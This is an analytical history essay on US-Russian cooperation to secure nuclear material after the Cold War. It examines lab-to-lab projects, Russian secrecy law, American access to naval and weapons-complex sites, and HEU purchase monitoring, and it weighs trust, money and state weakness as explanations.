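*Russian-American MPC&A* (Augustson and Phillips, 1996) describes six contracts that the two laboratories signed in two days. Five were for parts of a computerised system for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, and the sixth was for combining them into a demonstration for other Russian institutes. The planners divided the money about equally among Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment. That June the Americans also signed contracts with Chelyabinsk-70 and the Kurchatov Institute.

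Younger remembered Belugin pausing with the pen in his hand, as though thinking that he was taking "a hell of a risk". Younger was guessing at Belugin's thoughts, but the risk was real. Belugin was inviting Americans to work on the security of a Russian weapons laboratory, and he could lose his career if the political mood changed.

On the same trip Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was leaving with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin first said it could not happen because the punishment would be too severe. When Hecker persisted, he admitted, "It's a problem." More than two years had passed since Hecker first raised the subject. Both the scientists and the diplomats had needed about two years of talks to get that far, although the scientists look much faster if the count starts in April 1994.

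The scientists had also had some of these conversations in the diplomats' own meetings. From August 1992, Ronald Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos worked with Il'kaev and two colleagues on the storage facility that the Defense Department was planning for material from dismantled warheads. The project barely moved, but the experts used the time to discuss how a modern accounting system would work, and Mullen once drew one on a paper napkin. By the time Curtis gave his approval, they had most of a design. Paul White, who also took part in the round table, credited the breakthrough equally to these conversations and the physics experiments.

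### The two demonstrations

The Russians designed and built the demonstration at Arzamas-16 with American money, advice and equipment, and it was running by January 1995. It had 39 connected systems, about half of them Russian-made.

It showed how a storage facility could guard against its own staff. As under the old Soviet rule, people handled material in teams of three, with two handlers and a security officer. Each had to pass a palm reader, show a badge and enter a number, and the computer released a key only if the manager's office had given permission. When the team moved a container, one member scanned its bar code, which started a timer. An alarm sounded if the container did not reach the next room in time. The staff also measured the radiation from each container and stored the result as its "passport", which made it hard to swap in a different container. In the vault, the containers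 stood on trays that detected any change in weight.

This system was only a test bed, and the first work to protect a real stock took place elsewhere, in Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute.

Building 116 housed two small research reactors, Astra and Narciss. Their fuel came in thousands of pellets and baseball-sized balls, each containing a few grams of nuclear material, and the building held enough HEU for a bomb. A determined thief would not have had much trouble stealing it. In a photograph from 1994, the fence is so overgrown that it is hard to see. Talmadge writes that the only guard was an unarmed night watchman, while Bunn describes a guard with a pistol who waved staff through with few checks.

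The American and Russian teams put up new fences and cameras, cleared the bushes and trees, installed infrared sensors that detect body heat, and sealed the windows and every entrance except one. At the remaining entrance they installed a "people trap", a booth that scanned people for metal and radiation, checked their identity and weight, and locked in anyone who failed. They also counted all the nuclear material and put the inventory on a computer. The work was largely complete by the end of 1994.

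Talmadge estimates that the laboratories spent less than $2 million on their first projects. For that money they did far better than the diplomats, who had so far protected almost no weapons-usable material. But comparing Kurchatov with Elektrostal is not quite fair, because Kurchatov was a civilian institute in Moscow that had been independent of Minatom since 1992, so the Americans did not have to persuade the ministry to open it.

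The finished building helped persuade the ministry to open others. Senior American officials toured it in December 1994, during a meeting of the commission led by Vice President Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. Experts from Minatom's facilities came to a demonstration there in February 1995. A month later Arzamas-16 showed its model system to Mikhailov. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*, he was so impressed that in May he had the whole system moved to a conference room next to his office at the ministry in Moscow. Well over a hundred people from both countries saw it there in a single day, including the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary.

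Rose Gottemoeller, who had handled Russian affairs at the White House, told Talmadge that after the Kurchatov demonstration "suddenly Minatom was knocking on our door". According to Bunn, managers from other plants saw the modern equipment and saw that American money had bought it and paid the people who installed it. They then pressed Moscow for permission to do the same. These managers had not spent years befriending Americans, so trust explains why the first few sites opened better than it explains why so many others quickly followed.

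### Growth to the end of 1996

The laboratories' budget rose from $2 million in 1994 to $15 million in 1995 and $45 million in 1996. Combined funding for the two programmes was about $41 million in 1995, $99 million in 1996 and almost $115 million in 1997.

The number of sites grew as well. In January 1996 O'Leary and Mikhailov signed a one-page statement that opened six more facilities, two of them in the weapons complex. Talmadge lists the sites where each programme had begun work and rates them by how much weapons-usable material they held and how secret their activities were. Her lists give these totals for the end of 1996:

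| | Lab-to-lab | Government-to-government |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where work had begun | 9 | 16 |
| Rated high for nuclear material | 5 | 1 |
| Rated moderate for nuclear material | 4 | 6 |
| Rated low for nuclear material | 0 | 9 |
| Rated high for secrecy | 3 | 1 |

The laboratories' nine sites included both weapons design laboratories, the Siberian Chemical Combine at Seversk and the plutonium plant at Zheleznogorsk. The government programme reached more places, but many were universities and research institutes with small stocks. Its only highly rated site was Mayak, where the Russians still limited American visitors to areas comparable to those Russians had seen at Hanford.

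Talmadge takes this as evidence that the laboratories' method worked better. But part of the difference arose because the government programme concentrated on civilian facilities, which were bound to be less secret, while the laboratories concentrated on Minatom's defence sites. The laboratories' access to the defence complex is stronger evidence, since they got in when the diplomats had spent two years failing to get HEU onto the agenda.

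Because they trusted each other, American and Russian scientists got a good deal of work done at Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, but here too a count of sites overstates access to buildings. Russian law barred foreigners from some of the most secret buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. In late 1995 the two sides agreed to upgrade security in those buildings without Americans entering them, using assurances such as photographs and written certificates. As late as January 2001, American teams had not been able to enter 73 per cent of the buildings in Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories.

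### How trust is supposed to have worked

Hecker and Talmadge do not simply claim that people who like each other cooperate. They describe three practices that turned good relations into permission.

At Arzamas-16 the American and Russian teams planned the work together, writing the plan in both languages and designing the system around what the Russians wanted to run. The Russian experts therefore had a stake in it and could defend it as their own. By contrast, American officials had drawn up, without Russian help, the proposal to fix the worst sites first, and it offended the Russians it was meant to assist.

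The scientists also divided up the lobbying. Hecker described this as "you work your government, we'll work our government". Los Alamos dealt with the Energy Department and Congress, Arzamas-16 dealt with Minatom, and the two governments had little direct contact until there was a detailed plan to approve. By then people on both sides had committed to it, and officials found it awkward to refuse.

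Bunn attributes this to incentives. A mid-level official in Moscow gained nothing from better locks at a distant plant, and a leaked secret could ruin his career. The scientists at the plant gained money, interesting work and the respect of their American peers, so they had good reason to argue with Moscow. They could also make arguments that would have sounded suspicious coming from an American. The laboratories needed very few people to agree to the early physics work. They consulted only two officials in Washington, and apparently few people in Moscow besides Mikhailov knew what they were doing.

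This order broke down in 1995, when the two governments decided to write a joint report on nuclear security for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. By then the laboratories had a tentative plan for work across the Russian complex, including the four serial production plants for warheads. The American defence and state departments insisted on putting the plan in the report before the Russian scientists could win over their own government. Russian agencies that had not known about the plan reviewed it in detail and struck out the four plants. The presidents never received a final report.

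Talmadge takes this as evidence that the scientists' approach worked and that officials spoiled it. But the plan may have survived until then because its opponents in Moscow had not heard of it. If so, the scientists' success depended on avoiding attention, which would probably have become harder as their budget grew.

The third practice was meant to deal with the most dangerous opponent, the FSB. According to Talmadge, Russian scientists brought FSB representatives into the early, informal talks about each project, which made the service less likely to veto it later. The idea is sensible, but the only evidence she cites is an email that Hecker sent her in 2004. She also reports that the FSB was already restricting what individual sites could negotiate in late 1995 and 1996, so any goodwill from those talks did not last long.

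Talmadge considers one rival explanation at length. Governments often do the easy work first, so early success and later trouble might only mean that the easy sites had run out. She answers that the scientists began with some of the hardest sites, including Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its first bomb. She adds that a separate programme with the Russian navy, which kept the same small team of scientists throughout, avoided the later disputes over access. Her first point is persuasive about the choice of sites but less so about the choice of buildings within them, since the laboratories' work at Arzamas-16 began with a demonstration that contained no nuclear material.

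### What the participants' accounts can show

Nearly all of this history comes from people who took part in it. Talmadge interviewed Russians and Americans in 2002, and she warns that some refused to talk, others would speak only anonymously, and memories can be wrong or biased. Many of her quotations about the early years come from the 1996 Los Alamos round table. She also corresponded with Hecker and Bunn and thanks both for their advice, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be.

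The participants' accounts of the sequence of events are reliable. The contracts are dated, other visitors saw the upgraded buildings, and the accounts differ only on minor points, such as whether Curtis gave his approval in March or April 1994. The participants are also the best witnesses to how the negotiations felt, and they can explain better than any document why a telephone call succeeded after months of diplomatic notes had failed.

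They are less reliable on why it worked. In 1996 the laboratories wanted more money for the programme. By 2002 the Energy Department had merged the two programmes and taken control from the laboratories, which many of the scientists resented. At both times they had reason to credit their own methods. Officials who preferred central control had the opposite bias, and told Talmadge that the laboratories had chosen projects almost at random and sometimes promoted their own products.

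The main gap in these accounts is the lack of any explanation from Mikhailov, who approved the physics, the contracts and the demonstrations. He may have trusted the Americans he met at the test sites. He also had about a million people in Minatom's cities to support, and he had complained to Hecker in February 1992 that no American money had arrived.

Even at Los Alamos, not everyone accepted the simplest version of the story. Joe Pilat, who also took part in the round table, thought Soviet scientists before 1991 had mostly kept within limits their government set, and he warned against imagining that they had been free to do as they liked. He also thought Russian officials were at least as much to blame as American ones for the deadlock between the governments.

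Hecker later helped to fill the gap with a book of some 30 accounts by Russian and American participants, described in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Doomed to Cooperate*. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former first deputy minister of atomic energy. *Cooperation in a Closed Nuclear City* (Toevs, 2023) quotes him as saying that the two countries were in the same boat and that their weapons scientists "were doomed to work on these things together". He was describing a shared danger, which can make people cooperate before they trust each other.

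Hecker's own view hardly changed. In his epilogue (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023), he called science a unifying force, "unlike politics". Yuri Churikov, who worked on nuclear security at Chelyabinsk-70, also believed the two sides had built real trust, but thought it depended on "normal state-to-state relations".

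## The Russian argument for limiting access

Many of the Russians who worked with Americans on nuclear security wanted the help but still thought some buildings should stay closed. At a seminar in November 1999, specialists from Russian nuclear enterprises called American aid "decisively important", according to notes in the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol (Nuclear Control) Digest* (2000). They concluded that without it, most enterprises would have begun modernising their security in 1999 at the earliest and solved only part of the problem. But the notes also give the Russian view that the access problem was mostly "far-fetched" and that American insistence on entry was "arousing suspicions".

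Hostility is an unlikely explanation for this. The PIR Center, a Moscow research group, held the seminar with an American institute, and its five largest donors at the time were all American. However, the notes are the centre's own summary, not a statement the participants agreed on.

### Why a nuclear power might refuse at any price

Russia still relied on nuclear weapons to deter the United States. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian specialist on strategic arms, said at a conference in late 1999 that the nuclear powers had kept deterrence after the Cold War ended. An American who studied a Russian warhead plant might learn how the components fit together, how many warheads the plant could handle in a year and how its guards would respond to an attack. Visitors would still have this knowledge if relations soured, even if Russia sent back the equipment. On this view, no amount of aid would justify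 access, and a refusal does not mean that the plant is hiding something shameful.

Some Americans accepted that Russia was taking a real risk. The foreword to *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) describes the risks that both presidents took in 1992 as "almost implausible", since Russia was admitting former enemies to its secret cities. Valery Semin of the Russian Foreign Ministry thought donors had overlooked this risk. He complained in 1999 that they sometimes told Russia "you must open all gates" or get no assistance, although Russia had laws on the matter. He was speaking mainly of talks about naval nuclear waste with European and other donors, not only the United States.

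According to GAO, Energy Department officials answered that their teams had to enter buildings to confirm what material was there, design suitable protection, see that the equipment was properly installed, and check that staff were using it as intended. At some sites the Russians showed the teams only the perimeter. At Seversk, a team did not verify the material it was protecting and put security systems around material of little use for making a bomb.

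The Russian argument for limiting access is most persuasive at the serial production plants and weapons laboratories, where a visitor might learn about warheads. It is weaker for a storeroom of metal or fuel, where the Americans mainly needed to know what kind of material was inside and how a thief might reach it. The National Academies' *Political Challenges to Cooperation on Nonproliferation*, a joint study with Russian experts, found that access had "plagued the programs from their inception" and that project managers often worked out solutions as they went along.

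### What the secrecy law covered

The main rules were in the Law on State Secrets of the Russian Federation (1993). Its list of secrets includes how Russia makes, stores and disposes of nuclear weapons, their components and the material in them. It also covers the location, purpose, design and degree of protection of especially important facilities. This wording comes from a version amended up to 2007, but Talmadge cites a similar summary from 2000. To design an alarm system, an American team needed to know what a building contained, how it was laid out and how guards protected it, all of which was secret at a weapons site.

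The law also defines carriers of secrets broadly, to include physical objects and "physical fields" that reveal information through images or signals. A warhead component would fit this definition, and so, it seems, would the radiation coming from it. An American could therefore learn a secret by looking at an object or holding a detector near it.

The law did not ban foreigners completely, but let the government set the procedure for their access to secrets. To pass secrets to another country, the government needed an opinion from an interdepartmental commission and a promise from that country to protect them. Russia could also declassify information if it had made an international commitment to exchange it openly. The law therefore restricted a plant director much more than it restricted the government, which could have opened more buildings by agreement.

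Directors had good reason to be cautious, because the law made them responsible for protecting the secrets at their enterprises. The FSB, one of the bodies that enforced secrecy, placed its own people in nuclear institutes as "deputy directors for security". A Russian who worked in a closed city told Talmadge that these officials were highly sceptical of cooperation.

Amendments in October 1997 widened the law and made the FSB responsible for investigating breaches, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. Bellona warned that all information about military bases and radioactive waste was now secret. The group had an interest in the matter because a colleague was facing trial and believed the amendments were meant to help convict him. Its warning was probably too broad, since the amended law still bars officials from classifying information about the environment or about accidents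 that threaten public health.

An American needed a visa, permission to enter the closed city, and then permission for the site and the building. By about 2000, even scientists who had made the trip many times faced intrusive vetting and a six-week wait for a visa. Russians needed passes too. The Russian edition of Forbes counted 42 closed territories behind barbed wire and armed patrols, according to *Russia’s Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations* (Aftergood, 2011). The easiest way to get a pass was to have a close relative living inside.

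Secrecy also kept out Russians with a professional reason to visit. Minatom's facilities frequently denied the nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, entry to important buildings, and FSB guidelines discouraged visits by outside Russian companies. This supports the claim that Russia had not invented its rules to frustrate Americans. It also means that nobody independent was checking security in some of the buildings closed to the Americans.

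Russia has since extended this kind of vetting well beyond weapons work. Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025) describes a decree that requires scientists, from March 2026, to get permission from the science ministry and the FSB for research projects with foreigners. A review can take up to 70 days. The law firm Lidings explains that the rules apply to civil research.

### Equal access at Mayak and Hanford

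At Mayak, Russia let Americans see only the counterparts of what Russians had been allowed to see at Hanford, a simpler rule than its secrecy law.

This rule spared the Russians who applied it from having to judge how much harm a visit might do, and it let them tell Moscow that Russia had given away no more than it had received. It also made the United States partly responsible for the limits. The Americans had closed parts of Hanford to Russians for their own reasons, so they could hardly object to the principle. They could try to gain more access to Mayak by opening more of Hanford.

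Talmadge cites the rule as an example of how negotiations between governments made both sides rigid. But the rule did not prevent useful work. By February 2001 the Energy Department had paid to cover trenches at Mayak with interlocking one-tonne concrete blocks. The trenches held over 15 tonnes of plutonium in more than 5,000 containers, each with a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal.

The rule's main flaw was that the two countries needed different things from a visit. Americans had come to Mayak to find out where a thief could get at plutonium, while Russians were not trying to repair Hanford's security. The most vulnerable building at Mayak might well have been one that the rule kept Americans out of because its American equivalent was closed.

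Russians did see a good deal in the United States. Arvid Lundy, a Los Alamos specialist on export controls, describes one of the later visits in *The Beginnings of the American Lab-to-Lab Export Control Interactions*.

| Date | Visitors | American site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Soviet test scientists | Nevada, to measure an American nuclear test | Los Alamos Science |
| February 1992 | Directors of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 | Los Alamos and Livermore | Talmadge |
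| October 1993 | Arzamas-16 physicists | Los Alamos, for joint experiments inside the fence | Los Alamos Science |
| 1994 | Russian nuclear security experts | Hanford, to see how it guarded plutonium | Bunn |
| July 1994 | Five staff of the Kurchatov Institute | Energy Department headquarters and Los Alamos | Lundy |

None of these visits was to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. If Russia had applied the Mayak rule everywhere, Americans could have used these visits to claim access to parts of its weapons laboratories, but not to its four serial production plants.

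Russian specialists did not object to openness in general. Dvorkin praised the exchanges under START as "unprecedented" and said the United States had nothing like them even with its allies. START, however, was reciprocal, unlike the aid agreements.

### Spying under cover of cooperation

The most serious accusation was that the Americans used the programme to spy. Talmadge cites articles from 2001 and 2002 in local newspapers in Sarov and Chelyabinsk, both near weapons laboratories. The articles reported fears that foreign intelligence services were working "under the cover of scientific cooperation". She treats the alleged spying as a pretext for restricting travel, and reports no proven case of spying by an American nuclear security team.

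The suspicion had some basis, though. Lundy recalls that on a visit to Chelyabinsk-70 in 1998, his hosts showed him a monument to the anti-aircraft crews who shot down the American pilot Francis Gary Powers in 1960. Powers had been flying his U-2 spy plane to photograph their laboratory. Hecker had admitted an intelligence motive behind the early contacts, and Congress had asked for reports on Russia's tactical warheads. Even without catching a visitor spying, a Russian security officer could expect American agencies to be interested in what the visitors had seen.

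The Americans replied that their teams needed to know about locks, buildings and types of material, not weapon designs. Specialists on both sides had some practice in keeping these subjects separate. In 1991, Lundy and Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70 sat on a United Nations committee that listed the equipment inspectors should look for in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Each followed his own country's secrecy rules, which differed somewhat, and the committee finished its list in a week. The example is of limited use, though, because it is easier to avoid revealing secrets in an equipment list than in a security plan for a particular building.

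### Donated equipment and exposed weaknesses

Security officers also worried that American equipment might contain hidden functions. Sensitive Russian sites could install a device only after it was certified as safe, effective, and not rigged to collect intelligence. For years the certifier was Eleron, Minatom's own maker of security equipment, which had a commercial reason to find fault with foreign products. The certification requirement is good evidence that Russia feared hidden functions, but it does not show that anyone found one.

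The simplest American answer was to buy Russian equipment. At the Kurchatov Institute and the naval sites, nearly all the equipment was Russian except the cameras and computers, which a security officer would probably have trusted least. The leader of another project insisted on using only American equipment for physical protection and even had a reinforced steel door shipped from the United States. In 1998 the programme tried to stop buying from Eleron, which backfired because Eleron was close to the officials whose approval the Americans needed. By 2001 project teams were choosing Russian equipment more often because sites could repair it more easily.

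Russia also had reason to fear that American visitors would publicize its weaknesses. GAO's 2001 report included a photograph of a gate left open and unattended at a Russian nuclear facility. At another site, guards did nothing when GAO's auditors set off the metal detectors, and an intruder could easily have cut the alarm system's exposed cables. GAO did not name the sites when it described these failings, although it had named the Kurchatov Institute in its 1996 report.

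Congress considered such reports a normal condition of spending public money, but they embarrassed Russian officials and touched on the kind of information that Russian law kept secret at weapons sites. Keeping quiet about an open gate would not have stopped a thief from using it, so the grievance better supports reporting some findings confidentially than keeping auditors out.

### National pride and American contractors

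Some Russians resented being told what to do by the country that had won the Cold War. In June 1993 Lundy gave a talk about export controls on a riverboat between Moscow and Nizhny Novgorod. Partway through, a man shouted at him in Russian and walked out, waving at the audience to follow, but nobody did. Lundy learned afterwards that the man had called him a "capitalist pig" who wanted to keep Russia out of world markets. This was only one man's reaction, but several calmer Russians on the boat also said they were reluctant to restrict exports before they had found any customers. Lundy thought this understandable, since some Minatom facilities were getting less than a tenth of their normal budgets.

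Participants in the 1999 seminar had more practical complaints. They agreed with an estimate, which they attributed to GAO, that only a sixth of the nuclear security aid for Minatom's enterprises had reached Russia. Plants accepted expensive American equipment because it was free, then left it in its packaging when they realised they could not afford to maintain it. When the Interior Ministry moved a guard unit, the equipment donated to the unit went with it.

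American officials could reply that Congress might not have paid for the programme if it had not favoured American suppliers. The participants said that the share reaching Russia had grown substantially over the previous two or three years. Some also blamed their own side, and one said Russia had "no concept, no plan, no goals" and ought to propose projects instead of waiting for the Americans.

The grievance about money probably made the dispute over access worse. An American official might have counted the whole budget as payment for access, while a plant director would have counted only the equipment and wages that arrived.

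### Disagreements among the Russians

Russian institutions disagreed about American help from the beginning. In October 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister, visited Washington and urged Congress to approve $400 million. He estimated that dismantling 15,000 Soviet warheads would require $2 billion for new storage alone. A month later Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the Defence Ministry directorate that guarded nuclear weapons, told American officials that he doubted their help was needed. In December, as Budjeryn and colleagues record, Mikhailov's ministry proposed using the aid to build a plutonium store under joint "safeguards". The ministry was evidently willing to accept some outside checks on a building it wanted but could not afford.

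As head of Minatom, Mikhailov often persuaded the security services that cooperation served Russia's interests. It helped that he called himself a hawk. But not everyone in his ministry welcomed Americans. Lundy found a willing partner on export controls in 1993 at the Kurchatov Institute, which was outside Minatom, but didn't find one inside the ministry until 1996. He thought the Americans had been ready for at least two years by then.

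The weapons laboratories wanted the joint work to continue on terms they had already negotiated. At the 1999 seminar, the Russian specialists argued for keeping, perhaps with amendments, the existing document on how to show that they were using American equipment properly. One speaker said the dispute was about the partnership between the laboratories, though it might look financial. The FSB had less to gain from the work than the laboratories did and would share the blame for any leak. It became much more powerful after 1998.

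The navy was the most open. By January 2001 American teams could enter all 36 of its buildings that held nuclear fuel, and work had begun at 41 of its 42 nuclear weapons sites. The navy had insisted on keeping the same American team and Energy Department manager throughout. Admiral Nikolai Yurasov, who ran the Defence Ministry's nuclear safety inspectorate, helped calm the FSB and opponents in the military. Some experts think thefts of naval fuel in the early 1990s had frightened the navy into cooperating. Talmadge doubts this, because equally serious thefts elsewhere did not have the same effect.

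Americans could not enter 11 of the 89 civilian buildings that needed better security. A far larger share of buildings was closed in the weapons complex, which fits the argument that Russia was protecting its warhead secrets. The argument does not explain so well why the navy was more open than the civilian sites, which should have been the most open if secrecy alone had decided who got in. However, some sites that the Americans classed as civilian also did military work. At Elektrostal, for example, Minatom kept Americans away from the highly enriched uranium that the plant made into reactor fuel for the navy, even as the navy was letting them into the buildings where it stored its fuel.

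## Whether money, trust or a weak state explains the access

Secrecy alone cannot explain why the Russian navy let Americans into its fuel stores while Minatom kept them away from the uranium for that same fuel at Elektrostal. The other possible explanations are money, trust and a weak state, and each would have produced a different pattern of access. If money bought entry, Americans should have had the most access where the United States spent the most. If trust mattered most, they should have had the most access where the same people had worked together for years, whatever the budget. If Russia was too weak to keep them out, access should have fallen everywhere as the state recovered, roughly from 1998, when Vladimir Putin took over the FSB.

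The weak-state explanation has two versions. A poor government may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, which is hard to distinguish from the explanation that money bought the access. A disorganised government may have nobody able to stop a determined minister. Talmadge partly supports the second version, since she thinks Mikhailov could approve the early joint physics because the state was so weak in 1992 and 1993. But she also blames that weakness for the deadlock in the official talks in those years. Weakness could remove either the officials able to block access or those with the authority to grant it, so it does not predict much unless we know which Russian officials the Americans were dealing with.

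### The navy's fuel stores

The naval programme is the best evidence that trust mattered. Both it and the upgrade of Building 116 grew out of the contract that Los Alamos signed with the Kurchatov Institute in 1994. The institute designed the Russian navy's reactors and trained its nuclear staff. In 1995 the navy itself asked the institute to act as a go-between with the Americans. This gave the Americans a partner in Moscow that the admirals already knew.

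In February 1996 the scientists signed a protocol on how they would work. It called for one small, experienced American team to handle all the projects, and four laboratories each supplied one member. The team and its Russian partners visited sites in both countries and then took on one facility at a time. Formal approval came in July 1996, when the Energy Department, the navy and the institute issued a joint statement after drawn-out negotiations. By then work had begun at the Northern Fleet's main fuel store near Murmansk.

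That store, known as Site 49, was a serious target for a thief because, according to GAO, it held tens of tonnes of weapons-usable material. The Americans helped the navy enlarge the bunker to hold fuel from poorly protected places around the fleet. They strengthened the walls and ceilings, installed cameras and radiation monitors at the exits, and gave the guards helmets, bulletproof vests and radios. The work ended in September 1999, and a similar store at Vladivostok was ready a year later.

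American and Russian experts assessed each site together before and after its upgrade, but the team did not carry out formal inspections. Morten Bremer Maerli, a researcher who interviewed many of the participants, thought the Americans probably learned enough from what their Russian colleagues volunteered to make up for not inspecting.

The naval programme cost little compared with the wider effort. Talmadge reports that it received less than 10 per cent of the nearly half a billion dollars the United States spent on nuclear material security in 1996–99, then about $13 million in fiscal year 2000 and $9 million in 2001. She suspects the small budget helped, because officials in both capitals saw little worth fighting over. When Energy Department headquarters threatened to give the work to another laboratory, the staff of a powerful senator from the lead laboratory's state defended the existing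 team.

Her account leaves the role of high-level political support uncertain. She says the programme had steady support at the top, but also quotes Maerli's view that it may have lacked high-level interest and benefited from being left alone. Both could be true at different times. She admits that many details are unclear, and most of those she does give come from Maerli's two articles.

### What the 2001 figures count

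The comparison between the navy and everyone else depends on figures the Energy Department gave GAO for its February 2001 report. The department had identified 252 buildings in Russia that needed better security, and its teams could not enter 104 of them.

| | Civilian sites | Naval fuel sites | "Weapons laboratories" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings needing better security | 89 | 36 | 127 |
| Buildings Americans could not enter | 11 | 0 | 93 |
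| Share they could not enter | 12% | 0% | 73% |
| Buildings with finished systems | 51 | 21 | 9 |
| Spending on security systems to September 2000 | $131.3 million | $54.5 million | $134.9 million |
| Spending per building | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

The percentages are correct, but two column headings are misleading. "Weapons laboratories" covers ten closed cities, and only 61 of the 127 buildings were in Sarov and Snezhinsk, not counting three at the Avangard warhead plant in Sarov. The rest were at plants that assembled warheads, enriched uranium or made plutonium. The naval column includes storage aboard refuelling ships and 13 buildings at the Kurchatov Institute, which had welcomed Americans before the navy did. Without the institute, the navy's perfect record covers 23 buildings, which is still impressive, but the fleet did not achieve it alone.

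The naval sites received the least money in total because they had the fewest buildings. Dividing GAO's spending figures by its building counts shows that they received about as much per building as the civilian sites and more than the weapons complex. This weakens the idea that the programme with the least money gained the most access. It does not show that money secured access either. Access may have led to the spending, because the department could hardly spend much on a building its teams were unable to enter.

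The American decision to withhold money is a better test of whether money explains the access. In September 1999 the Energy Department stopped signing new contracts at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four serial production plants because Russia would not let American teams in. Seventeen months later the department had a draft agreement with Minatom promising greater access, which the pressure may have helped to produce, but the 93 buildings were still closed.

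The row on finished systems is also a problem for the trust explanation. By early 2001 the Americans and Russians had finished the systems in 58 per cent of the naval buildings and 57 per cent of the civilian ones. The Energy Department had run the civilian work from headquarters since 1997, an approach Talmadge thinks did great damage, while the naval team had stayed together. The naval work had started later, so it was probably moving faster. But outside the weapons complex, the two methods' results differed much less than their reputations suggest.

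The most useful comparison is within the navy. In 1999 the navy asked the Americans to help protect its warheads as well as its fuel. Work soon began at nearly every warhead site, but by January 2001 the navy had let American team members into only seven of the 42. At the others they could drive past, park nearby or walk up to the perimeter. The department relied largely on photographs and the navy's written assurance that the equipment was in place.

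The host was the same, the cooperation had been going well for three years, and the navy itself had requested this expansion, but the contents of the buildings were different. The navy opened every fuel store but only about one warhead site in six, which suggests that sensitivity mattered a great deal even among people who trusted each other. Trust seems instead to have let the work go ahead without entry. The Energy Department accepted photographs from the navy while refusing new contracts at Sarov for lack of access, so part of the contrast between the two programmes came from decisions in Washington.

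### A sale that put monitors in both countries' plants

In February 1993 the two governments agreed that the United States would buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into low-enriched uranium for American power stations to use as fuel. The price was $12 billion over 20 years, according to EVS, an organisation that helped to keep American monitors there. That is more than 20 times what the Energy Department had spent on nuclear material security in Russia by September 2000.

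The United States wanted to confirm that the uranium had come from weapons, and Russia wanted to confirm that the Americans were using it only in reactors, so each country admitted the other's monitors. Russians could visit the enrichment plant at Piketon, Ohio, and five American fuel factories, as *HEU Transparency Program* describes. Americans could visit the four main Russian plants that processed the uranium: Mayak, Seversk, Zelenogorsk and Novouralsk.

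The Americans had the most access at Novouralsk. They opened an office there in August 1996, and up to four monitors had daily access to the plant year-round, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit group in Washington. They made periodic visits to the other three plants.

The plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with uranium of much lower enrichment. *U.S. Transparency monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU purchase agreement* explains that monitors could watch both steps and read the plants' processing and accounting records. At first they could do little else. *Implementation of U.S. transparency monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU purchase agreement* records that negotiators added instruments and that the number of monitored plants rose from two in 1996 to four.

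One instrument was a portable detector that measured the radiation from a container to check how enriched the uranium inside was. The monitors took between 2,500 and 3,000 such measurements a year from 1997, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024). In 1999 the programme added equipment that monitored the blending continuously, including when no American was watching.

Monitors still could not trace the uranium back to a particular weapon, because none of the four plants on the list took warheads apart. They could confirm that the uranium was weapons-grade and watch the plants dilute it, but the Americans had paid for access to uranium that no longer had the shape of a weapon part. GAO (1999) reviewed the arrangement at Congress's request and also examined proposals for further checks.

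American access lasted about as long as the uranium purchase. *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013) reports that Russia had converted and delivered 472.6 tonnes' worth of highly enriched uranium and expected to finish in December 2013. Monitoring in the American plants was to continue until the last of the fuel had left them, probably into 2015.

This is the hardest case for the weak-state explanation. Americans made four visits to Zelenogorsk in 1997 and six in 1998. By 2005, Putin was in his second term and the security services were much stronger, yet the Americans planned 24 visits across the four plants that year, in addition to keeping the office at Novouralsk. If Russia had let foreigners in only because the state was weak, it should have ended their access once the state recovered.

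The sale fits the money explanation better than any aid project does. Aid came as fences, cameras and wages for a particular task, while the sale gave Russia two decades of income from a product, which it would have put at risk by refusing the monitors. Russia also got its own monitors into American plants, which the aid programme never offered on the same scale. We cannot tell from this case how much of the access Russia gave in return for the payments and how much for the right to monitor American plants.

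The sale did not open every building nearby either. By 2001, Novouralsk was the only one of the ten weapons cities where all the buildings that needed better security, five in its case, had at least some American equipment. Mayak also took part in the sale, but it had equipment in one building out of 18. Across the four cities in the sale, 17 of 48 buildings had equipment, compared with 15 of 79 in the other six. This difference is consistent with the sale having improved access, but it may also reflect that enrichment plants had fewer warhead secrets to protect than Sarov did.

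### China and the warhead safety exchange

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines the related question of when a country will give a rival the technology to make its nuclear weapons safer and harder to steal. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that rivals can share a simple device by passing on little more than the idea, but a complicated one depends on know-how that engineers pick up by working together and will share only if they trust each other. He extends this argument to AI.

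He cites Russia as a case where such a relationship succeeded. Under a December 1994 agreement, usually called the warhead safety and security exchange, American and Russian weapons specialists shared unclassified information on how to prevent accidents and theft. The United States did not share comparable technology with China, although American scientists had known their Chinese counterparts for years.

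Ding's cases concern technology leaving the United States, not Americans entering foreign sites, so they test the trust explanation only indirectly. The history of the Chinese contacts tests it more directly because it includes visits to weapons sites. Siegfried Hecker recounts this history in a memoir published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). It differs from the Russian case in nearly every respect relevant to the money and weak-state explanations.

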